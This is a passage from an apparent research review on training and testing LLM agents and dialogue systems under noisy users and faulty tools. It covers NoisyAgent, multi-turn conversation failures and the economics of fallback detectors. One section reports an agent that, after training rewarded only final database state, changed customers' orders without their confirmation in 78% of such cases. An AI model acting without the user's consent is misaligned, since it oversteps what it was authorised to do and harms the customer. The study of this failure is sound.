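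A third reason is chance, because each benchmark contributed only 25 tasks. One task can change a score by up to four points, and a lucky run on the clean tasks makes the loss on the altered ones look larger. Chance cannot explain the gap between the two DeepSeek models, though, because their scores on the altered tasks differ by 33 points over 300 attempts each. The Toolathlon tasks are also not a random sample, since Xu and colleagues kept only the 25 of 79 for which all the runs finished within their computing budget.

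Scores on clean inputs are still useful for choosing a model, because they predicted quite well which models would stay ahead when the inputs were altered. On Toolathlon, the ranking of the ten models was almost the same with altered inputs as with clean ones. The main exception was DeepSeek-V4-Flash on APEX-Agents. Clean scores were poor predictors of the share of its performance that a model would lose.

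Xu and colleagues then read all 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had solved the clean task but failed the altered one. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong. In two, it briefly expressed doubt. In the remaining run, it clearly identified a problem but then stopped work without asking the user or checking the source. The most common mistake, in 13 runs, was to accept a false value and carry it through to the final result.

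They conclude that agents rarely notice bad inputs, but they audited only one model's failed runs. If the agent noticed a missing figure, asked for it and then succeeded, that run would not be among the 30 they audited. Measuring how often agents notice bad inputs would require reading the successful runs too.

Noise can also make an agent use more tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) even when it succeeds. With altered inputs, successful runs by one model, Hunyuan-3-High, used 73% more tokens on average, and the number of successes per million tokens fell by 44%. The median hardly changed, so most runs used about as many tokens as before and a few used far more, typically because the agent kept repeating similar attempts.

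False tool descriptions lowered the same model's success by 21 points, compared with about five when a tool was missing or when the list included a tool that did not exist. One description wrongly stated that a tool could open only certain types of file. A tool with a false description still runs without an error message, so the agent gets no sign that the description is wrong. Each figure comes from about 20 altered tasks, too few to measure the difference precisely.

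## Training language model agents on noisy conversations

Training on noisy data helped the restaurant systems and the intent classifiers, at least against the kinds of noise they were trained on. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) ask whether it also helps LLM agents, which are usually trained with cooperative simulated users and working tools. Their method, NoisyAgent, makes some of the simulated users unclear and some of the tool results faulty.

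### Learning from the better attempts

The restaurant systems learned by imitating the correct response at each turn, but developers often train agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts the same task many times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and an evaluator gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training then makes the words and tool calls of the better attempts more likely and those of the worse attempts less likely.

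Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of this training, compares each attempt with the others at the same task. If attempt $i$ earns the reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the group's average reward, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. Then $\mu$ is 0.25 and $\sigma$ is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the rewards don't distinguish better attempts from worse ones, so Chen and colleagues leave the group out.

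Every step of an attempt receives the same advantage. If an agent asks a sensible question and later cancels the wrong order, training discourages both.

### Adding noise to the practice runs

NoisyAgent builds on GSPO, a close relative of GRPO, and changes the practice runs as follows:

1. Training starts with clean attempts only.
2. For user noise, a language model changes the simulated user's behaviour before an attempt begins, so that the user is ambiguous, is inconsistent or adds irrelevant information. The user's goal stays the same.
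3. For tool noise, the language model replaces some tool results during the attempt with errors, truncated records, misleading information or superfluous detail.
4. The method computes the advantages of clean and noisy attempts separately.
5. When the success rate on noisy attempts comes within 0.05 of the rate on clean ones, the noise becomes more severe and affects more attempts, up to half of them.

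To see why step 4 matters, suppose that six of eight clean attempts at a task succeed but only two of eight noisy ones do.

| Attempt | Advantage in one group of 16 | Advantage in separate groups |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, success | +1.00 | +0.58 |
| Clean, failure | −1.00 | −1.73 |
| Noisy, success | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| Noisy, failure | −1.00 | −0.58 |

If noisy and clean attempts were in a single group, the noisy ones would have an average advantage of −0.5 simply because they are harder. Training would then tend to discourage whatever the agent does when a tool fails, including sensible reactions. With separate groups, the average advantage in each is zero, and a success under noise gets three times the advantage of a clean one.

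A weakness of the rule in step 5 is that an agent that nearly always fails can satisfy it, because the gap between its clean and noisy completion rates is also small. Qwen3-8B would already have satisfied the rule before any training, when it completed 1.75% of VitaBench's travel tasks with clean inputs and 0.75% with noisy ones.

### Results for two models

Chen and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, with 8 and 32 billion parameters. They tested both models on τ²-bench and VitaBench, and on AgentNoiseBench's noisy versions of those benchmarks. In the table, "ordinary training" means GSPO without noise.

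| Model | Tasks | Ordinary training, clean test | Ordinary training, noisy test | Training with noise, clean test | Training with noise, noisy test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Retail | 46.5 | 31.8 | 47.6 | 36.4 |
| 8B | Airline | 37.5 | 32.5 | 40.0 | 38.0 |
| 8B | Telecom | 39.0 | 34.4 | 40.8 | 38.4 |
| 8B | Food delivery | 21.3 | 16.0 | 22.3 | 21.5 |
| 8B | In-store services | 23.0 | 15.0 | 24.0 | 16.3 |
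| 8B | Travel | 4.5 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| 32B | Retail | 58.6 | 37.7 | 60.3 | 43.2 |
| 32B | Airline | 46.5 | 39.0 | 49.5 | 46.0 |
| 32B | Telecom | 43.9 | 39.3 | 45.4 | 43.4 |
| 32B | Food delivery | 27.3 | 23.8 | 29.0 | 28.8 |
| 32B | In-store services | 30.5 | 17.5 | 32.3 | 22.0 |
| 32B | Travel | 9.0 | 7.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 |

*Tasks completed (%), averaged over four attempts*

On retail tasks, the untrained 32B model scored 49.1% with clean inputs and 31.1% with noisy ones, a gap of 18 points. Ordinary training raised both scores, but the clean score rose more, so the gap grew to about 21 points. After training with noise, the gap was 17 points, only slightly smaller than the untrained model's. As a share of the clean score, however, the loss to noise was clearly smaller, at 28% compared with 37% before training and 36% after ordinary training.

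The gap nearly closed on some other tasks. It fell from 3.5 points to 0.3 for the 32B model on food delivery, but stayed at about 8 points for the 8B model on in-store services.

On retail tasks with noisy inputs, the 8B model also made fewer tool calls after training on noisy conversations, averaging 11.4 per conversation compared with 13.7 after ordinary training. Its replies were almost twice as long. They were also about twice as long on clean tasks, where there was less to explain.

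In one noisy retail conversation, a customer confirms that they want to return a keyboard and a mouse. The untrained model has already found both orders, but it starts recommending desk lamps and never processes the return. The model trained with noise returns both items. Chen and colleagues found 23 retail tasks that the untrained model failed and the noise-trained model completed. In 78% of them, the untrained model had gathered everything it needed and then failed to act. They compared the noise-trained model only with the untrained one, so training without noise might also have fixed many of these failures.

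### Noise in every run

Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time, using the 8B model and the food delivery tasks.

| Training | Noisy test (%) | Clean test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 21.5 | 22.3 |
| Noise of fixed difficulty | 20.0 | 21.5 |
| No noise | 16.0 | 21.3 |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.3 | 14.8 |
| No training | 11.8 | 13.8 |

When every training attempt contained noise, the model learned almost nothing, even about clean tasks. Increasing the difficulty gradually seems much less important, since training without it lowered the score on noisy conversations by only 1.5 points, or six conversations out of 400.

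However, the result for noise in every attempt may have two causes. The schedule depends on the gap between clean and noisy attempts, so removing the clean attempts must also have disabled the schedule, at least in its original form.

This harm does not always occur. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model to make single tool calls. They altered the requests, the lists of tools or the tool descriptions. The model's accuracy on altered tests was 46.3% when they altered every training example and 46.1% when they altered half of the examples.

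The difficulty of the task probably explains the contrast. The untrained 8B model completed only 14% of clean food delivery tasks. Noise makes successes rarer, so more groups contain only failures, which give the agent nothing to learn from. A single tool call is much easier, and *AgentRobustBench* rewards the tool's name and its parameters separately, so one failed attempt can still earn more reward than another.

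Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, give a similar explanation for their results in travel planning. They trained the agent with tools that failed at random and tested it with working tools. Failure rates of up to 5% per call made little difference, but a 10% rate clearly lowered the final score. In a plan that needs nine tool calls, at least one call fails in 61% of attempts at a 10% rate, compared with 37% at a 5% rate.

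Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench2Robust*, disturbed about 40% of tool calls, with at most five random faults per conversation, and their agent still learned, so 10% is not a general limit. As in NoisyAgent, they mixed clean and disturbed attempts. They also made the failures harder in stages and gave the agent written advice on recovery during training.

### Does noise improve performance on clean tasks?

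NoisyAgent beat ordinary training on the clean test in all 12 rows of the results table, by 0.5 to 3 points. Chen, Cai and colleagues conclude that noise promotes more general reasoning and decision-making. The average gain on the clean test was 1.5 points, compared with 4.2 on the noisy tests.

The gains on clean conversations are too small to support that conclusion firmly. The 32B model's gain on retail tasks is eight more successes in 456 conversations, and two equally good agents could easily differ by that much. The consistency across 12 rows is weaker evidence than it appears, because all the noise-trained results come from one 8B model and one 32B model. If one training run went well by chance, all six of its scores could rise together. Chen, Cai and colleagues average four test runs but report no standard deviations or repeated training runs, which would show how much scores vary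 by chance.

Meituan, the Chinese company where several of the NoisyAgent researchers work, had already used the same idea for a larger model. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes the results on clean tasks more modestly, as "comparable or even slightly better". Two experiments from other groups found no measurable change on clean tasks.

| Experiment | Clean, without noise in training | Clean, with noise | Noisy, without noise in training | Noisy, with noise |
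|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat, τ²-bench | 87.1 | 88.2 | 62.2 | 67.1 |
| LongCat, VitaBench | 28.6 | 29.3 | 13.3 | 20.5 |
| *AgentRobustBench*, 3B model | 63.8 | 64.3 | 40.4 | 46.3 |
| *Bench2Robust*, 4B model | 64.3 | 64.5 | 20.1 | 26.4 |

*Success or accuracy (%). The* Bench2Robust *comparison is with the untrained model, the others with ordinary training.*

Independent evidence therefore supports the benefit on noisy tests. The safest reading of the clean-test results is that a suitable amount of noise does no harm.

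Agents that learn by writing notes seem to be more vulnerable. In *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning*, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied agents that turn their experience into reusable written instructions while the model stays unchanged. Learning from clean experience raised average scores by 2.6 to 6.5 points. Learning from noisy experience preserved only 25% to 42% of that gain, even when the later tasks were clean. The noise included irrelevant files, gaps in the record of an attempt, and results attached to the wrong attempt. An agent may write down a bad rule after one misleading experience and then follow it in every later task. In a smaller experiment with spreadsheets, agents tested under noise did no better after learning under the same noise than after learning from clean experience.

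### How closely the practice resembles the test

Eight of the 12 NoisyAgent researchers also worked on AgentNoiseBench, and the training noise closely resembles the test noise. Both papers add user noise and tool noise, and most of the types are the same. The test therefore measures how well agents handle familiar kinds of noise more than how well they handle unfamiliar users.

The training and test tasks may also overlap. The main text describes training on newly generated tasks, but the appendix lists tasks from τ²-bench and VitaBench and mentions no separate test set. Any overlap should help ordinary training too, so it would inflate the methods' scores more than the differences between them.

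*AgentRobustBench* gives an idea of how much it matters that training noise resembles test noise. In one of its tests, tools have misleading names or descriptions. A model with ordinary training got 18.8% of these cases right. Training with typing errors, rewordings and duplicate tools raised this to 23.0%. When the training also included misleading names and descriptions, with the same number of examples, accuracy reached 30.3%. Unrelated noise provided a little over a third of the total gain.

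Some of that transfer came from the model retrying more often. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues also tested tools that returned an error on the first call, which never happened in training. The model stopped without making a second call in about 240 cases, down from 380. The number of wrong second calls rose slightly, so some of the extra attempts failed.

Training noise could also come from records of real faults. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) describes collecting 177,700 tool results from nine public benchmarks, of which 24,510, or 14%, were errors. The researchers sorted these errors into eight kinds and inserted them into new practice tasks. Because the errors come from benchmarks, they may differ from those in a company's booking system.

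### Faulty tools and incomplete users

Most of the independent evidence for noisy training concerns tools. In some *Bench2Robust* conversations the agent must retry a failed tool, in others it must switch to an alternative, and in others no tool can complete the task. Training raised the 4B model's success under tool failures by 6.3 points on 402 retail tasks it had not practised on. Written advice on when to retry or switch, which the developers updated after each conversation, raised it by 16.8 points without any training. The two together raised it by 20.7 points, so a developer might reasonably try the advice first. Each model had only one training run here too.

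Agents also make faulty tool calls of their own, so training without deliberately added noise can still teach them to recover from some errors. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning corrected 41% of failed tool calls on its next step, compared with 27% for the original model.

Users whose messages arrive incomplete are a harder case. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced random sentences in the simulated user's replies with "[inaudible]". The simulated user was not told which sentences were missing but could repeat them if asked. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO on retail tasks from τ²-bench and on ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks.

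| Users in training | τ²-bench, complete users | τ²-bench, 40% missing | ToolWOZ, complete users | ToolWOZ, 40% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7 | 32.0 | 77.3 | 69.0 |
| Complete | 53.9 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 74.6 |
| 40% of sentences missing | 47.1 | 39.2 | 85.9 | 74.8 |
| Mixture of 0%, 20% and 40% | 51.0 | 43.1 | 86.1 | 77.8 |
| Gradual rise from 0% to 40% | 52.9 | 42.2 | 86.5 | 75.4 |

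*Tasks completed (%)*

The mixture did best with incomplete users, by two to three points. Bao and colleagues regard this as chance, because three training runs of the same set-up with a smaller model differed by up to 6.1 points. That variation is larger than every clean gain in the NoisyAgent results and most of the noisy ones, although Bao and colleagues' test was also smaller and therefore less precise. An experiment with this much variation could miss a real benefit of two or three points, but its results make a large benefit from this kind of practice unlikely.

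The two findings are compatible. Chen, Cai and colleagues combine user noise and tool noise in one score, so their gains could come mainly from better handling of faulty tools. They also study users who are unclear, not users whose words are missing, and they use larger models. Scoring the two kinds of noise separately would remove much of this uncertainty.

Asking more questions is not enough either. When Bao and colleagues told the agent that replies might be incomplete, it asked questions roughly five times as often after a gap, but its success rate barely changed. They also restarted 150 conversations from points where the user had apparently lost a necessary detail. Restoring the lost words raised the average reward by 11 points. Asking the user once to repeat them recovered 41% of that gain, or 25% after the researchers corrected errors in how they had selected the restart points.

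A more successful method has the agent write down what it needs, what is missing and what it has tried. Training then compares attempts at points where these notes match, so a good question can earn credit even if the conversation fails later. With incomplete users in training and testing, this raised the 4B model's ToolWOZ score from 74.8% to 81.5%. Some of the gain may come from a short preliminary round of imitation training, since plain GRPO reached 80.6% with the same start and only complete users in training.

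Fine-tuning on more realistic conversations may help agents handle difficult users. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), this kind of imitation training raised a model's success rate from 67.5% to 75.0% with standard simulated users, but only from 21.3% to 25.0% with difficult ones. Most of the gain with difficult users came from those who keep doubting what they have already decided. The model improved little with sceptical, incoherent or impatient users.

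Training with complete users can also teach an agent to act without confirmation. In the τ²-bench experiment, Bao and colleagues tested cases where the missing sentence was the customer's "yes" to a proposed change. The untrained 4B model asked again 74% of the time and went ahead with the change 18% of the time. After training with complete users, it went ahead 78% of the time. The reward depended only on the final state of the database, so the agent was not penalized for acting without the customer's consent.

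## Explanations for the failures compared

The most general explanation for all the failures described so far is that training corrects only the mistakes it penalises. The agent that went ahead without the customer's "yes" illustrates this.

### Training says nothing about unseen turns

A developer trains a model $f$ by minimising its average error on $n$ examples:

$$\hat f=\arg\min_f\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

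Here $x_i$ is the dialogue history up to the user's latest message, $y_i$ is the correct response, and $\ell$ is 0 for a correct response and 1 for a wrong one. (In practice, training uses a smoother measure such as $-\log P(y_i)$.) Suppose that a share $\alpha$ of the inputs in service are of a kind that training never contained, and that the rest resemble the training data. The expected error in service is then

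$$R_{\text{service}}(f)=(1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{seen}}(f)+\alpha\,R_{\text{unseen}}(f)$$

Training makes $R_{\text{seen}}$ small but puts no limit on $R_{\text{unseen}}$, because the sum includes no unseen turns. Reweighting the examples doesn't help either. To match the inputs in service, we would have to weight each example by its frequency there divided by its frequency in training, and for an unseen turn the divisor is zero.

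After clean training, the memory network and the sequence-to-sequence model with attention both had $R_{\text{seen}}=0$ for API calls, so no test on clean data could have distinguished them. On bAbI+, the memory network got 72% of the calls wrong and the sequence-to-sequence model about 50%.

This account is almost certainly true, but it would fit nearly any result. It does not predict which mistakes a model will make, or even that it will make any. The more specific explanations are useful because evidence could show them to be wrong. Shalyminov and Lee describe behaviour outside the training data as unpredictable, yet many of the mistakes follow a pattern. Shalyminov blames small training sets in particular, but size matters less than coverage, since a million fluent restaurant dialogues would still contain no self-corrections.

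### No way to decline

Suppose a restaurant system has four actions, none of them a fallback, and the user types a random string of letters. The string itself tells the network nothing, but the history still affects the scores, and at this point in a booking an API call usually comes next. Softmax divides $e^z$ for each action's score $z$ by the sum over all the actions, with these results:

| Action | Score (invented) | Probability with four actions (%) | Probability with a trained fallback (%) |
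|---|---|---|---|
| API call | 4 | 93.0 | 4.7 |
| Ask for the area | 1 | 4.6 | 0.2 |
| Ask for the price range | 0 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Say goodbye | −1 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Fallback | 7 | – | 94.9 |

Without a fallback, the system queries the database with an apparent confidence of 93%. Lowering all four scores by six would not change this, because the factor $e^{-6}$ cancels out. The probabilities show only how the actions compare, so they cannot show that none fits.

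A fallback output helps only if the training data contains examples in which declining is right. Turn dropout and counterfeit turns both supply such examples. Their success is strong evidence for this explanation, with turn dropout raising the share of foreign requests rejected from 0% to 75% in its best case. However, the explanation covers only turns that call for a fallback. After a self-correction, the right API call was available, but the models still produced a wrong one.

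### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a rule that works throughout the training data because of a pattern that does not hold elsewhere. In clean restaurant dialogues, a long message always contains a request, and each slot has only one value. Hupkes and colleagues found errors that match these two rules. The model skipped its greeting when the user's greeting was long, and it chose almost at random when a slot had two values.

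The evidence on values is stronger than the evidence on length, because hesitations and restarts alone caused almost no wrong API calls. The long greetings also contained unknown words, so length may not have been the cue. Padding a greeting with familiar words would show whether length alone makes the model skip ahead.

Shortcuts also explain why training on one kind of noise hardly helped with another in the LAUG experiments. New examples rule out only the shortcut they contradict.

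### Disturbed histories

An odd turn also stays in the history, where it can disturb later responses. If each turn has a probability $\pi$ of being odd, the history at turn $t$ contains at least one odd turn with probability

$$1-(1-\pi)^t$$

With $\pi=5\%$, this is 40% by the tenth turn, so the share $\alpha$ of unfamiliar inputs can be much larger than the share of unfamiliar messages. The harm this does varies. In the tests by Lee and Shalyminov, damage to the original turns accounted for about a tenth of the fall on Task 6 and a third on the cinema dialogues. It accounted for the whole fall in the in-car test with GLMP, because that test did not score the inserted turns.

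A well-known experiment seems to contradict this explanation. In *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019) trained three models on ordinary conversations. At test time, they shuffled, reversed or deleted utterances in the history, and did the same to the words within utterances. Two of the models were recurrent (LSTMs with and without attention), and the third was a small transformer, which relies on attention instead of reading word by word. The conversations came from bAbI Task 5 and three other datasets, two of them small talk.

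They measured perplexity, which for a correct response of $m$ words is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log P(y_i)\Big)$$

where $P(y_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to the $i$-th word. A perplexity of 4 means that the correct words typically had a probability of one in four.

In most cases, perplexity barely rose when Sankar and colleagues altered the conversation history. On a set of everyday conversations, shuffling the words within every utterance raised the transformer's perplexity from 28.73 to 28.88. An LSTM with attention replied "How much is it?" to a shopkeeper whether or not the preceding sentences were scrambled. Sankar and colleagues conclude that the models use far less of the history than they receive.

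The restaurant results are less uniform, which is easier to see after converting perplexity to the typical probability of a correct word.

| History | LSTM | LSTM with attention | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 78 | 94 | 93 |
| Utterances shuffled | 2 | 2 | 69 |
| Last utterance deleted | 18 | 13 | 78 |
| Only the last utterance kept | 39 | 10 | 19 |
| Words shuffled within utterances | 73 | 76 | 93 |
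| All nouns deleted | 72 | 78 | 69 |

*Typical probability of a correct word on bAbI Task 5 (%), calculated from average perplexities*

When the utterances were out of order, the transformer's perplexity rose from 1.07 to 1.45, which cut the probability it typically gave the correct word from 93% to 69%. The same rise of 0.38 would be negligible at a perplexity of 28.73. The recurrent models' performance collapsed. Sankar and colleagues count a strong reaction as a good sign because it suggests that a model follows the course of the conversation. The reaction may also be due to distribution shift, since no training dialogue had its utterances in random order. A model that relies on its position in the script would react in the same way.

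The weak reactions to shuffling and deleting are compatible with the damage done by added turns. Those changes put nothing new into the history, whereas a self-correction adds a second city and a capability question adds names that the system may copy. A model that ignores word order is unaffected by shuffled words but can still fail on self-corrections. Perplexity can also barely reflect wrong values in API calls, because it averages over every word of a response and most of those words belong to stock phrases.

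Many responses require little dialogue history. In *Investigating Effect of Dialogue History in Multilingual Task Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), a model matched the reference exactly in 78.6% of cases with one turn of history and 84.5% with four. On a smaller set of examples, apparently those that refer further back, it matched 40.7% with one turn and 83.0% with three. When a model's responses change little after its history is disturbed, the conversations may therefore be as much the cause as the model.

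### Language models that receive a task in pieces

The best evidence on conversation history in large language models comes from an experiment without any odd turns. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces. In one, a school maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will take before Jay is ready, then gives the rate, the target and the melting in separate messages. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will give three hours, but the correct answer is five.

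GPT-4o-mini simulated the user, revealing at most one piece of the instruction per turn and choosing the piece that best fitted the conversation. The experiment tested 15 language models on six kinds of task, with ten runs per instruction and over 200,000 conversations in all.

| Task | GPT-4.1, one message | GPT-4.1, in pieces | Gemini 2.5 Pro, one message | Gemini 2.5 Pro, in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
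| Python functions | 96.6 | 72.6 | 97.4 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 46.0 | 97.3 | 43.8 |
| API calls | 94.7 | 62.9 | 97.8 | 36.3 |
| Maths problems | 91.7 | 70.7 | 90.2 | 64.3 |

*Average score out of 100*

Across all models and tasks, scores fell by 39% in relative terms. The new wording of the pieces doesn't explain the drop, because models kept 95% of their original score when they received all the pieces as a list in one message. A conversation over several turns doesn't always lower scores either. Translation scores held steady when the document arrived two sentences at a time, presumably because a new sentence doesn't change the translation of the earlier ones.

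Laban and colleagues then divided the fall into a loss of ability and a loss of reliability. For the scores $S$ from the ten runs of one instruction, they define

$$A=\text{percentile}_{90}(S)\qquad U=\text{percentile}_{90}(S)-\text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

Aptitude is roughly the score in a good run, and unreliability is the gap between good and bad runs. When instructions came in pieces instead of all at once, aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%, to about 50 points. Setting the models' randomness to its minimum did not solve the problem. GPT-4o's unreliability dropped to about 3 points for complete instructions but was still about 30 for instructions in pieces, since one different word early on can change the rest of the conversation.

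The division between aptitude and unreliability depends partly on how they are measured. Four of the six tasks allow only right or wrong answers. If a model solves a complete instruction in all ten runs but solves the same instruction given in pieces in only six, its aptitude stays at 100 and its unreliability jumps from 0 to 100. Almost any partial loss on such tasks will therefore count as unreliability. Still, the models can often solve the task in pieces, so the failures do not come from a simple lack of ability.

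Laban and colleagues trace the problem to early answers. In the Python and maths tasks, conversations in which the model first attempted a solution in the first fifth of the turns scored 31 on average, against 64 when its first attempt came in the last fifth. This correlation may not be causal, because the instructions that lead to early answers may also be harder. But the solutions also grew longer from one attempt to the next, as if the models kept building on their old assumptions.

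In a more convincing test by Laban and colleagues, the user responded to a failed conversation in pieces by repeating all the pieces in one final message. GPT-4o's average score rose from 59.1 to 76.6, so the final message rescued about 43% of the failed conversations. Given the same list in a new conversation, GPT-4o scored 90.9. Even if every failure there was on an instruction that had also failed in pieces, starting over would have rescued about 78%. The old conversation itself therefore hurt performance, even though the user had repeated every fact and, according to the version of the paper published in 2026, had also said that the earlier solutions were wrong.

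Newer models have the same problem, though its size is uncertain. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward, the average fall shrank from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found a larger fall for GPT-5.2, from an average of 91% over four tasks to 48.5%, even though the pieces were revealed in a logical order. DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 94.7% to 60.8% despite reasoning before it answered. GPT-5.2's successors may do better.

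### Too little information, or too much history?

Liu and colleagues reject the view that the models are unreliable. They argue that a model has to guess what the user intends, and that it guesses what an average user would want. If $C$ is the conversation, $I$ the user's intention and $R$ the response, then

$$P(R\mid C)=\sum_I P(R\mid I)\,P(I\mid C)$$

The first factor is the model's skill at a known task, and the second is its understanding of what the user wants. On this account, understanding fails because the conversation leaves out necessary information, so neither a larger model nor better training can solve the problem. The proposed remedy is a second language model, the mediator, which rewrites the conversation as one complete request and passes only that to the assistant. This raised GPT-5.2's average from 48.5% to 72.6%.

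The argument holds for the early turns, when the model has to guess, but not for the last turn, when the user has revealed every piece. The mediator succeeded with only the conversation and some general rules drawn from a few other examples, so the conversation must have contained most of the information needed. One of those rules was to ignore the assistant's own replies, so the gain supports the view that old replies cause the failures at least as strongly as it supports the view that mismatched intentions do.

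The evidence also counts against their claim about training. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to respond to a task given in pieces as they would to the same task given all at once. The models then reached 92% to 100% of their scores on complete instructions. No stronger model was involved, so the models already had the ability, but ordinary training had not taught them to use it in a conversation. This is the same general explanation, applied to the structure of a conversation instead of its wording.

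Forgetting seems a less likely cause. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a memory system that retrieves facts from earlier turns, its average rose only from 53.6% to 56.5%, compared with 73.9% for the mediator.

### Input taken on trust

Training on clean conversations also leads a model to treat users' requests as clear and tool outputs as correct, so nothing prompts it to ask a question or check a record. Two results fit this explanation. In the audit of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agent did not point out any problem in 27 of 30 failed runs with altered inputs. In Laban's experiment, the models were free to ask for details but usually attempted a solution at once in four of the six tasks.

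A false expectation about users is at most part of the problem, because warning the models helped little. When Laban and colleagues told the models that the conversation would probably be incomplete and take several turns, scores rose by only about 1%. After a similar warning, Bao and colleagues' agent asked far more questions but succeeded hardly more often. A model also has to recognise what is missing and make good use of the user's answers.

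### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The lack of a fallback matters least for LLM agents, because a language model can always write that it doesn't understand. Crude shortcuts based on wording also seem less important, because the models' performance dropped little when they received the pieces as a list. Good evidence supports both the harm from old replies and the tendency to treat input as reliable, but the two are hard to tell apart, because a model that treats its input as reliable may answer too early and then treat its own answer the same way.

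One way to separate them is to keep the user's messages fixed and change only the assistant's earlier replies.

| What the model reads before its final answer | Prediction if old replies do the damage | Prediction if scattered information does |
|---|---|---|
| The user's messages and its own replies | Low score | Low score |
| The same messages, each followed by "Noted" | High score | Low score |
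| All the information in one message | High score | High score |

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) takes this approach, intervening on the model's own replies to test whether they cause the fall in performance. Evidence from real conversations already suggests that they may. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), replacing all of a model's earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often left the quality of its next response unchanged, and full histories sometimes carried errors from one turn to the next. However, 36.4% of users' messages made sense without any history, so these conversations may be easier than a task given in pieces. *MAIGO* (2026) applies the idea in training, using cleaned histories as the reference.

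A model that answers too early may not register that the request is incomplete, or it may register this and answer anyway. Distinguishing these explanations requires a different experiment. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) provides 423 conversations with each turn labeled for whether the user has supplied enough information yet, so researchers can compare the labels with the model's internal state. In 21% of the conversations the request is complete early, so a probe cannot succeed just by counting turns. If the internal state separates complete from incomplete requests and the model still answers both, training should reward it for asking for the missing information. If the state does not separate them, that reward would mostly produce more questions, including unnecessary ones.

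## What the failures mean for a chatbot in service

Companies usually rely on a benchmark score when they launch a chatbot, but that score depends on how many unusual turns the benchmark contains. Suppose a system gets 95% of ordinary turns right and 60% of unusual ones. If 1% of the test turns are unusual, it scores 94.7%. If 15% of turns in service are unusual, the same model gets only 89.8% right, and its error rate nearly doubles. The share of conversations with at least one mistake will be higher still, because each conversation has several turns.

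A test also ends with the conversation, but a real customer may come back the next day. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 43% of customer service chats on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao in August 2024 led to another contact about the same problem within seven days. People handled nearly all of these chats, so repeat contacts are common there even without a chatbot. But a test that checks only the database at the end of a conversation cannot show whether a chatbot makes them more common.

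Alibaba gave its LLM agent only standardised problems, which suited it and made up less than a tenth of all chats, but a worker still took over in 65% of the chats it handled. The agent dates from 2024, so a current one would probably need less help.

### One detector in two services

A detector of OOD turns can do well in a test and still turn away mostly valid requests in service. Take a detector that catches 75% of OOD turns and wrongly rejects 6% of valid ones. These rates are illustrative, although the HCN came close to them after turn dropout. If a share $\pi$ of all turns are OOD, the share of its rejections that are right is

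$$\text{precision}=\frac{0.75\,\pi}{0.75\,\pi+0.06\,(1-\pi)}$$

In the restaurant dialogues with insertions, about 19% of turns were OOD. A booking service might have far fewer, say 2%.

| Per 10,000 turns | 19% OOD | 2% OOD |
|---|---|---|
| OOD turns | 1,900 | 200 |
| OOD turns rejected | 1,425 | 150 |
| Valid turns rejected | 486 | 588 |
| Share of rejections that are right | 75% | 20% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but in the second, valid turns outnumber OOD turns by 49 to 1. Rejecting 6% of valid turns there would produce more false rejections than there are OOD turns, and the F1 score would fall from 75% to 32%. To keep a precision of 75% in the second column, the detector could reject only about 0.5% of valid turns. A published F1 score for the fallback therefore applies only to the mix of valid and OOD turns in that test.

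If a chatbot wrongly rejects 6% of valid messages and its mistakes are independent, 39% of customers who send eight valid messages will have at least one rejected.

The share of OOD turns can also be high. Most of the distinct messages that triggered the smartwatch assistant's fallback were background speech or television. A developer therefore has to measure the share in the service itself.

### The cost of each mistake

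Whether 588 needless rejections are too many depends on how much harm the 150 correct ones prevent. If a wrong action does harm $W$ and a needless fallback does harm $F$, the detector is worth having at 2% OOD only when $150W>588F$, which means a wrong action must be about four times as harmful as a needless fallback. At 19% OOD, the detector is worth having even if a wrong action is only about a third as harmful.

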